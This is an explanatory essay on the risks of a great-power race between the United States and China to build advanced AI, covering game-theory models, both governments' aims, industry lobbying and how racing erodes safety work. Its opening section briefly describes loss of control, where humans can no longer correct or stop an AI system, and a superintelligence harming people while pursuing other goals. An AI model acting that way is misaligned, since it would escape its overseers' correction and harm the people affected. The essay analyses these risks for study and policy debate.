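# Risks from a great-power race to build advanced AI

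## The race, its players and the basic terms

A great-power race to build advanced AI is a contest between national governments, above all those of the United States and China, in which each side wants to be first and adjusts its pace to the other's. Scholars of technology and security have worried about such a race for more than a decade. They fear that governments, and the companies that build AI under them, would take risks to stay ahead that they would not otherwise take, and that some of those risks would also fall on everyone else. Observers disagree about whether the two countries are already racing. Arguments about the effects of a race rely on a few terms and two simple game-theory models.

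### What the two sides would be racing to build

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost all fields. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs or fieldmice. Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" more loosely, for AI in general. Nobody knows when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. In a 2023 survey cited in the same paper, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here.

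Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Such a system could do harm without being hostile. Rendall and colleagues worry most about a superintelligence that harms people as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, for instance by using up resources they need.

A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Most of the case for racing depends on this idea. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a military advantage of this kind would require superintelligence to bring a very sudden leap in military power and to defeat nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals could build their own systems and keep rough parity, or step in and halt the project. A state that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons could resist domination. Katzke and Futerman assume for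 the sake of argument that superintelligence would meet both conditions, because advocates of racing need that premise, and then ask what else follows from it. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, disputes the premise, arguing that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent.

### How a race differs from other rivalries

Many people call the contest an arms race, which is a build-up of weapons with no finishing line. Britain and Germany built battleships against each other before 1914, and each new ship on one side gave the other a reason to build. But a race to advanced AI supposedly has an end. EA Forum's *AI race*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it as a competition to develop advanced AI first, with a "winner-take-all" structure in which the first team gets all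 or most of the benefits. Both kinds of race can happen at once, as when states compete over autonomous weapons while their companies work towards AGI.

It is an open question whether the AI race has a finish line. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, treats AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman are more careful. They allow that a state might profit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, whoever built it first. They also allow that if AGI spread as slowly as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution, the competition would be long and nobody would gain a decisive advantage.

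Commercial competition for customers, investors and a small pool of researchers can also push AI companies to cut corners. But companies are subject to governments, which can impose the same safety rule on all of them at once, and no authority can do that to two great powers. The consequences of losing also differ, since a company may go bankrupt while a state may fear for its independence.

Economic rivalry between states becomes a race once governments believe that coming second would be dangerous. In ordinary economic rivalry, a country that comes second in an industry usually goes on trading with the country that came first, and both may grow richer. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, used the terms "AI mercantilism" and "AI nationalism" for one form of this rivalry, in which countries spend heavily to keep AI capabilities at home and support national champions.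 Such policies can be wasteful and can sour relations.

Most analyses count two players. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, justify this simplification on the grounds that superintelligence would require an immense concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. The oiip paper argues that no state outside the pair can secure independent access to every layer of the technology. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though few of those could have afforded a frontier system. Treating each state as one decision-maker is a more serious simplification, because private companies build most frontier systems and their aims can differ considerably from their governments' aims.

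### Two games

People who set their pace by a rival's may still be making a mistake. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She argues that everyone in AI may be going fast even though it isn't clear that speed benefits them, even in purely selfish terms. To see when it does, one needs to know the payoffs. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, is a way of laying them out.

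Suppose two states, A and B, can each race or hold back. The numbers are illustrative and show how much each state likes an outcome, with A's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. A promise to hold back does not help, since each side would gain by breaking it. Critics of a moratorium (an agreed or unilateral halt to AI development above a stated level) usually have this game in mind when they argue that the United States will fall behind if it stops and China goes on.

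Now let a likely catastrophe cut the payoff of racing alone from 5 to 2.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to hold back if its rival does, because 3 beats 2, but still prefers to race if its rival races. This game is called the stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Either both hold back or both race, depending on whether each trusts the other to hold back. If A believes that B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should hold back when *p* is above one half.

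How much trust a state needs depends on the stakes. Katzke and Futerman, who call the stag hunt a "trust dilemma", give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. This is why they think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect. But different payoffs can reverse the conclusion, as another of their examples shows. In it, the American government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not, and it regards the two outcomes as equally bad. A government that cares about its survival above all would then build.

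One may object that the second table lowers only the payoff of racing alone, when a loss of control would also harm the state that held back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this objection further. In its model, the cost of catastrophe enters every player's payoff identically and so cancels out, which means that even an enormous shared catastrophe deters nobody.

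The arithmetic shows where that is right. Suppose the payoffs in the first table also include a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe worth −10 to both states whenever anyone races. Racing alone now yields 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, as in the stag hunt. Restraint alone falls to −2 and mutual racing to −1.2. If B is going to race regardless, A faces the same expected loss of 2 whatever it does, so the loss doesn't affect its choice and A races. If B would hold back, A's own decision creates the danger, so A prefers the 3 from holding back to the 2 from racing. The game is still a stag hunt, and the disagreement is therefore about whether "nobody builds it" is a realistic outcome. The risk also affects A's choice if a second racer adds to it. If two racers double the chance of catastrophe to two in five, mutual racing yields −3.4, and A does better to hold back even against a rival that races.

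Roussel and colleagues reach similar conclusions with a more detailed model, in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and the harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning safely. Both states race if they consider catastrophe less bad than a rival's victory and neither has much of a lead (the time or capability that separates the state ahead from the state behind). If they consider catastrophe worse than that, whether they pause depends on whether they trust each other to do the same, and if they consider it bad enough, both pause even without trust. In another case, the leader pauses but the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe. Even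 so, Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

A third possibility, which gets less attention, is that some governments may prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint because they expect large benefits and think disaster unlikely. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and it involves no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of this kind, in which two unsafe players get 2 each in a single round and two safe players get 1 each. If the risk that unsafe play builds up over the whole race can exceed about 13 per cent, two safe players do better in total than two unsafe ones, although unsafe play remains tempting in every round.

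Which game the United States and China are playing depends on what each government believes about the danger, not just on the technology. Cooperation requires those beliefs to match. If Beijing sees a stag hunt while Washington sees a prisoner's dilemma, Washington will race, and Beijing, knowing this, will race too.

### Where the worry comes from

The modern form of this worry comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the design of better AI systems. He argued that the first project to go through one might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which makes even a short lead very important. He also noted that rivals who feared this outcome might attack to prevent it. He had already worked with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman on a formal model of how competing teams might skimp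 on safety.

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world", and Elon Musk wrote that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* cites both remarks. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh responded to such talk in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), written in November 2017. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race, such as corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict, from the dangers of describing AI development as a race. If the story of a race can help to start one, politicians and researchers who repeat it bear some responsibility. The paper also explores other ways to frame AI development.

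Dafoe's research agenda followed in August 2018, from the Oxford institute where Bostrom worked. It discussed the race alongside four sources of catastrophe: lasting totalitarian rule, great-power war, superhuman AI that does not share human values, and a slow erosion of values as competitors give up what they care about to keep up. Dafoe thought the danger from badly designed superhuman AI was "likely much greater" if companies and countries were racing, since safety work plausibly takes time and money. He offered this as a reason for research and had little evidence for it, because such systems did not exist. The idea has since entered official politics, most visibly in 2024, when a US congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

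A race could do harm in four ways. Developers may put less effort into safety. Governments may present AI and the chips it runs on as matters of national survival, which international relations scholars call securitisation, and close off trade that used to be open. Armed forces may take control of research that companies and universities now run. And hostility between two nuclear powers may grow until one goes to war to stop the other from building advanced AI first.

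## Whether the United States and China are racing, and how suspicion feeds a race

Two governments are racing if they want the same thing, each thinks it matters a great deal who gets it first, and each would speed up or slow down when the other did. Countries can compete hard over chips, customers and engineers without meeting all three conditions. They can also both want to be first without paying much attention to each other. People who say the United States and China are racing often show that one of these conditions holds and assume the others.

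### What Washington wants

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the clearest official call for a race. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission's recommendations are not binding, and a journalist complained in The Obsolete Newsletter the same day that it had only "threadbare evidence" for the proposal.

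Joe Biden's officials seem to have had a similar aim without announcing it. Yi-Ling Lu's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, in Transformer, describes three ideas that became popular among them after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate for good. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, traces the change to 2021 and 2022, when officials who had worried about anybody misusing advanced AI came to worry about China in particular. They ended up with policies to help American companies reach AGI and to slow China down through export controls.

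The Trump administration talks more about the race and less about AGI. It titled its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race* and called victory "imperative" for the United States and its allies, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning means the world runs on American technology rather than Chinese technology. That is a contest for market share, which is much closer to ordinary economic rivalry than a race to build AGI would be.

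Trump speaks as if everything depended on coming first. When a reporter asked him on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). At the UN General Assembly later that month he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI, as reported in Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*. On 29 September he said that the race would have a winner and a loser and nobody in second place. He gave no deadline and no conditions for winning, as Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026) pointed out. Washington therefore says it values being first, but it is hard to tell what it wants to be first at.

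It is also hard to say whether Washington sets its pace by Beijing's. Trump's answer in September is what one would expect if it does. But he has drawn much the same conclusion from opposite estimates of China's position. In November 2025 he warned that China could "easily catch" the United States unless a single federal standard replaced the states' AI laws, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). In September 2026 he told the UN that America led "by a lot", and he still opposed anything that might stifle the technology. A government that wants lighter regulation whether its rival is close behind or far behind may be using the rival mostly to justify a policy it already wanted.

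The administration has also let the chip company Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. That inference is good if the race is to build superintelligence, since chips are one of the main things needed to build it. It is weaker if the race is the one Sacks describes, because he would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own.

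### What Beijing wants

In July 2017 China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) recounts that some Americans took this as the start of a new technological contest. The announcement is good evidence that Beijing wants to be first in some aspect of AI, but poor evidence about whether it is seeking superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, which Lu calls China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is about spreading AI through the economy, and its most urgent aims are growth and relief from the country's demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but only to say that China will explore its "development paths". The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity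 and the internet, all technologies from which latecomers also benefited.

Governments do not always publish their real plans, so it helps to look at what they do. Building AGI with the methods American companies use would take an enormous concentration of chips, and Lu reports no concerted move by Beijing to gather the country's computing power in one place. In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke likewise saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent and regard current methods as promising but probably inadequate.

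Other researchers, at Georgetown University's think tank CSET, agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but they argue that it has "by no means de-emphasized" the state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. They say that China is investing in large models of the American kind, in AI inspired by the brain, and in "embodied" AI, which learns continuously by acting in the physical world. A number of top Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI. If they are right, a programme to put intelligent machines into factories and streets may be both ordinary industrial policy and AGI research, and somebody who looks only for giant data centres would miss the research.

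Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, says in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet* that China "very much sees it as a race" and wants to be the leading force in AI because it regards the technology as a way to gain power. Some Chinese companies also describe their goals in the same terms as Silicon Valley companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a road map to superintelligence, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf and finally improves itself. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said that they want to build AGI, but they have fewer resources than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in all, by Lu's count, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Like OpenAI's plans, Alibaba's road map is a company's decision and not a government's.

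These accounts conflict less than they seem to. China can want to lead in AI, and pay for research into AGI, without believing that whoever builds superintelligence first wins everything. Evidence that it holds this belief is missing. Chinese companies let anyone download and modify many of their best models, with the government's support, which would be odd if the government expected a small lead to decide the world's future. The government may instead hope to gain influence by making capable AI cheap and common, which is how the analyst Lizzi Lee describes China's opportunity. But a state that was behind might also support open models to reduce the value of its rival's lead, so this support does not settle what China believes.

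Official statements from Beijing do even less to settle whether the two countries are racing. Speaking in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Before Xi's September visit to Washington, China's foreign ministry warned that "narratives of threat" get in the way of global governance. A government with no wish to race would say these things, but so would one that was behind and wanted its rival to slow down.

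Chips are the clearest case of China setting its pace by America's. After the United States restricted sales of advanced chips, China sped up work on its own chips, and in 2025 it limited exports of the rare earth metals that chipmakers need. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* calls this sequence of American controls and Chinese responses a "snowball effect". The two countries are therefore at least racing over the means of making AI, even if they disagree about what it is for. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists makes part of this point in the title of his 2025 essay, *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*.

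### The companies, and the story they told

The behavior of American AI companies fits the definition of a race much better than that of either government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are trying to build the same kind of system and watch each other's releases closely. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is real but "is being run between U.S. companies", with Chinese AGI as the justification. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among about five companies, or perhaps just two, and the other between the superpowers.

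In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed. Trump replied with the remark about keeping ahead of China. Companies that had long told Washington about a race with China now had a president who was unwilling to let them slow down.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim examined how that came about in *When the chips are down* (2026), the paper behind Lu's article. They followed it through public records such as newspaper advertisements, industry white papers, testimony to Congress and comments on government plans. They compared what executives and investors said about China with the policies they wanted and the contracts they won. They also traced money and staff between companies, foundations, think tanks and the White House.

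Warnings about China have featured in American debates over AI policy since at least 2017. That year, according to a New Yorker report cited by Lu, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions from the government to match it. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked for much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. In its 2025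 comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal, from data centres to copyright.

Others have found the same pattern. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how thoroughly the major AI companies adopted national security language in their comments on the plan. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare quote the line "we can't let China get the upper hand" from advertisements for a freeze on state AI laws.

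However, the companies wanted different policies. Nvidia used the contest with China to argue for selling chips there, while Anthropic used it to argue for withholding them. People with nothing to sell have told the story too. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the export controls, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. CSET and RAND, two think tanks that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's views, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Lu discloses that Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer. Lu acknowledges that some who tell the story are true believers with legitimate concerns.

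Records of this kind show who said what and who stood to gain. They cannot show what Washington would have done if the companies had kept quiet, and an interested party may still be telling the truth. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in "The most dangerous fiction", a 2026 book chapter, where he writes that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the evidence on Beijing's plans supports this claim, but CSET's findings and Arcesati's view are reasons not to treat it as settled. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, the Wire China article and *When the chips are down*, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for much of their case. The reading does not depend on him alone, however, because Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Kyle Chan of Brookings,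 who study China's AI policy, have given similar accounts of its priorities.

### How a race can start without anyone wanting it

A mistaken belief that two states are racing can lead them to race. International relations scholars use the term security dilemma for a situation in which steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, so that both arm even if neither is aggressive. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence, which includes whether there is an advantage in striking first, and on whether states can tell each other's defensive moves from offensive ones. A border fortress can't be used to invade a neighbour, but a tank division can either guard a country or invade one.

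| | Defensive and offensive moves look different | They look the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence is easier** | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone | Moves cause alarm, but neither side gains much by attacking |
| **Attack is easier** | Conquest is tempting, but a state that prepares for it gives itself away | Each side must assume the worst and has reason to act first |

Suppose Chinese analysts are studying satellite pictures of a very large data centre in Texas. From its size, cooling equipment and power lines, they can estimate how many chips it holds, but they can't see what the chips are doing. The same machines might run a shop's customer service, design drugs, look for holes in Chinese military networks or train a more capable AI system. The operator can switch between these uses by loading different software. The building therefore belongs in the right-hand column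 of the table. The owner's assurances don't change that, because the owner would give the same ones whatever the chips were doing. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, can't easily be counted, and that even the builders' measurements of what their systems can do are often wrong.

Which row the building belongs in depends on what one believes about AI. Some analysts expect advanced AI to help attackers, for instance by inventing biological weapons or finding the submarines that nuclear deterrence relies on. But AI can also strengthen defences against hacking, and countermeasures may keep the submarines safe. The strongest reason to put the building in the bottom row is the belief that whoever reaches superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. If that is true, the lead itself is a weapon, and a rival can't safely wait to learn how the owner intends to use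 it. If AI is more like electricity, as Chinese planners have suggested, the building is about as threatening as a power station.

The outcome also depends on how long a lead lasts. The Lawfare scholars point out that AI knowledge leaks out and others quickly copy it. oiip likewise finds that openly available models have consistently caught up with frontier performance within months. If this continues, being first is worth less than racers suppose, and the building in Texas is less frightening. But officials who expect an intelligence explosion think a lead of a few months may be enough.

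So talk about winning can do harm even when no new data centre is built. In the stag hunt of the previous section, a state holds back only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. When an American president says there is no second place, Beijing thinks American restraint is less likely, whatever he intends. A little direct evidence supports this. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan, whose opening line places the United States in a race for "global dominance". According to Lu, a Chinese participant there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes the mechanism the theory predicts.

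### The missile gap

The United States has raced against an overestimated rival before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used a rocket of the same type to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies soon forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of such missiles within a few years. Politicians spoke of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

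President Eisenhower had reason to doubt the forecasts, because American spy planes had found little sign of the missiles. But the planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and he did not want to make their secret flights public. In September 1961, after satellites had given a fuller view, American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably smaller, and the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles.

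By then the American build-up was under way, and correcting the mistake did not stop it. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration publicly revealed how far behind the Soviets were. The next year Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did it partly to make up for this weakness.

Even if China is not racing to build advanced AI, a mistaken American belief that it is could start a race. In the late 1950s, the United States paced its arms buildup against a Soviet lead that was mostly imaginary, and the buildup then became a real problem for the Soviet Union. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives a similar warning from the Manhattan Project, several of whose scientists later came to believe that misjudging German and Soviet progress had been a main reason for the project's lack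 of caution. The paper also finds evidence that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese AI, and it recommends that any government AGI project put serious effort into assessing China's progress, for example by tracking how much power its data centres use.

But the missile gap also gives sceptics a reason for caution. American analysts were badly wrong about when the Soviet Union would have more intercontinental missiles than the United States, but by about 1970 it did. Similarly, even if China has no crash programme for superintelligence today, it could have one in five years, particularly if American policy gives it a reason to start. Such a programme may also be harder to detect than a missile build-up, because satellites can photograph missiles on launch pads but can't photograph algorithms.

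### What the two publics and their officials think

An Edelman poll from November 2025, reported by IBTimes UK, found that trust in AI was 87 per cent in China and 32 per cent in the United States. Among young people, it was 88 and 40 per cent. If public demand were driving governments to race, opinion surveys should show it, but this poll asked about trust in the technology, not about beating other countries, so it doesn't directly measure support for a race. People who distrust AI may still want their own country to stay ahead, and those who trust it may not care which country leads. Answers about trust may also mean different things in China, where the government censors criticism.

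Still, the difference may explain why the China argument is so common in American politics. A government that wants to build quickly has to persuade a doubtful public, and the threat of a foreign rival is one of the few arguments likely to move people who don't much like AI. The Associated Press describes voters of both parties complaining about farmland, water and electricity bills as data centres spread, while Trump still supports building them. Beijing faces less public resistance, so it has less need to invoke a foreign rival.

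Evidence about the views of officials and experts comes mostly from conversations, which are easier to cherry-pick than poll results. Sheehan and his Carnegie colleague Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar write that Washington officials constantly ask them who is winning. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, sees AGI as a "heroic narrative" in the United States and finds no such story in most Chinese discussion. These impressions agree with both countries' policy documents, but they come from a few specialists, most of whom work in the West.

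### Whether the hostility came first

One can object that this account overstates AI's role, because the AI race is simply the latest form of an older hostility and without AI the two governments would race over something else. The dispute over Taiwan dates from 1949, and the United States and China began their trade war in 2018, years before most officials had heard of AGI. Some of the evidence above fits this view well. Samm Sacks told Transformer about what she called an open secret in Washington: "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Companies could use China as an argument only because politicians were already afraid of it.

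The objection also shows a limit of the security dilemma, since Jervis's argument applies to states that mainly want to be safe. If Beijing intends to take Taiwan by force when it can, American suspicion is partly correct, and reassurance might only make an attack easier. Even complete clarity about data centres would not remove the conflict over Taiwan.

Beliefs about AI also appear to affect policy, so hostility doesn't explain everything. The Biden and Trump administrations both treated China as the main rival, but they took different approaches to chip exports. Biden's officials, several of whom took AGI seriously, restricted the sale of advanced chips in 2022 and kept tightening the rules. Trump's advisers, several of whom think AGI is far away, loosened them. Nvidia also lobbied hard for sales and Trump had trade deals to negotiate, so beliefs about AGI may not explain the whole difference.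 Still, the comparison suggests that governments adopt harsher measures when they believe the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage than they would because of rivalry alone.

AI can also make older quarrels worse. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so anyone who thinks chips will decide the future has a new reason to fight over the island. Rhodium Group expects that China, if cornered by technology controls, will look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

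## Why a race could lower safety effort: the argument and the models

Competition does not always lead to corner-cutting, which here means doing less testing, safeguarding or safety research than one would do without a competitor. Airlines compete hard and still spend heavily on safety, partly because passengers would desert an airline whose planes crashed. Two states can likewise both want to be first, and watch each other closely, without either becoming careless. The usual argument that a race leads to corner-cutting has five premises.

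1. Being first is worth much more than being second.
2. Safety work costs speed.
3. The leader's lead is short, so a small delay can lose it the race.
4. Neither side bears, or even foresees, all the harm that its carelessness may cause.
5. Neither side can bind itself to be careful in return for the other's care.

If all five hold, each side does less safety work than it would alone, and less than the two would choose if they decided together. But each of the five can be more or less true.

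### How far the premises hold

The most disputed factor is the value of being first. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage. But the argument that a race could lower safety effort requires only that governments believe the winner would. A government that thinks second place means subjugation will cut the same corners even if it is wrong. The lack of evidence that Beijing holds this belief is therefore an important weakness in the argument, whether or not the advantage is real.

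Safety work takes time and computing power. A month spent testing a model for dangerous abilities delays its release, and chips can't train the next model while they run safety experiments. For this reason, Roussel and colleagues treat safety as a "tax on capability". But some safety work improves the product. In 2022 OpenAI researchers found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. Safety researchers had helped to develop that technique, and a company in a race has good reason to use it. The work at risk is the kind whose only benefit is a lower chance of a rare disaster, such as another month of tests that will probably find nothing. Nobody knows how much of the safety work that advanced AI needs is of this kind.

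Whether a lead is long enough for extra safety work depends on how long that work takes. A state that knows it is a year ahead can spend two months on extra tests without losing its lead, but states usually have to guess how far ahead they are. A state that is behind has no lead to lose, but it may cut corners because careful work would leave it behind for good.

Most of the harm from a worldwide disaster would fall outside the country that caused it. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and China about 17 per cent, so a government that counts only its own citizens ignores most of the victims. The preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a smaller example, in which criminals stole cyberweapons developed by the US government and used them against people around the world. Governments can also misjudge the risk, and a race favours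 those that underestimate it. If the true risk of deploying a system is 20 per cent, and two governments put it at 10 and 30 per cent, the one with the lower estimate will probably deploy first.

The standard historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some still worried about it until the Trinity test of July 1945, which the United States carried out anyway. Stafford and colleagues link the decision to fear of a German bomb, as does *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so the example doesn't show a government taking a risk to beat a rival that was still in the race. It may show that a project keeps the habits it formed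 in a race after the rival has gone.

No court can enforce an agreement between two great powers, but even without an agreement, each might hold back from racing because it fears how the other would respond.

### A race in which the laggard undercuts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the argument, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so each increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

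A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. At enmity 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the gap between them is Δ, a laggard that lets the leader win at safety *s* can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It can then expect roughly *s* − Δ, because its safety level is its chance of success. The laggard therefore does better by undercutting whenever *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to Δ/*e*, and it has no reason to go lower. If Δ/*e* is more than 1, the leader can take every precaution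 and still win.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.7 and the laggard's is 0.5. If both start with full safety, the laggard can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. The leader then cuts its own safety a little to get back in front, the laggard cuts again, and they keep undercutting each other. At enmity 1, they stop when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. At enmity 0.5, they stop when it has fallen to 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance. The laggard stops there because it would have to cut its safety below 0.2 to win, and letting the leader win already gives it an expected payoff of 0.2.

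If each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability density of a gap Δ is 2(1 − Δ), so small gaps are more likely than large ones. The risk at that gap is 1 − Δ/*e*, or zero if Δ is greater than *e*. Multiplying the density by the risk and integrating from 0 to *e* gives an average risk of *e* − *e*²/3, which is 2/3 at enmity 1 and 5/12 at enmity 0.5.

These numbers are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. When capabilities range from 0 to 1, a team can also make up for any gap in capability by cutting safety. The risk falls if capabilities range more widely, because capability then matters more than cutting safety.

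In this model, both teams cut corners even though they would suffer the disaster in full and know exactly how likely it is. Corner-cutting therefore doesn't depend on anybody escaping or overlooking the harm. Many people object that nobody would gamble like this with a catastrophe that would hit both sides. They are partly right, because teams in the model cut fewer corners when a disaster is much worse than losing. If losing to a rival is only a tenth as bad as a disaster, enmity is 0.1 and the average risk is just under 10 per cent. If losing is a hundredth as bad, the risk is about 1 per cent. Someone who thinks that a disaster would mean extinction, and that second place would mean a somewhat weaker country, should expect governments that share this view to be fairly careful.

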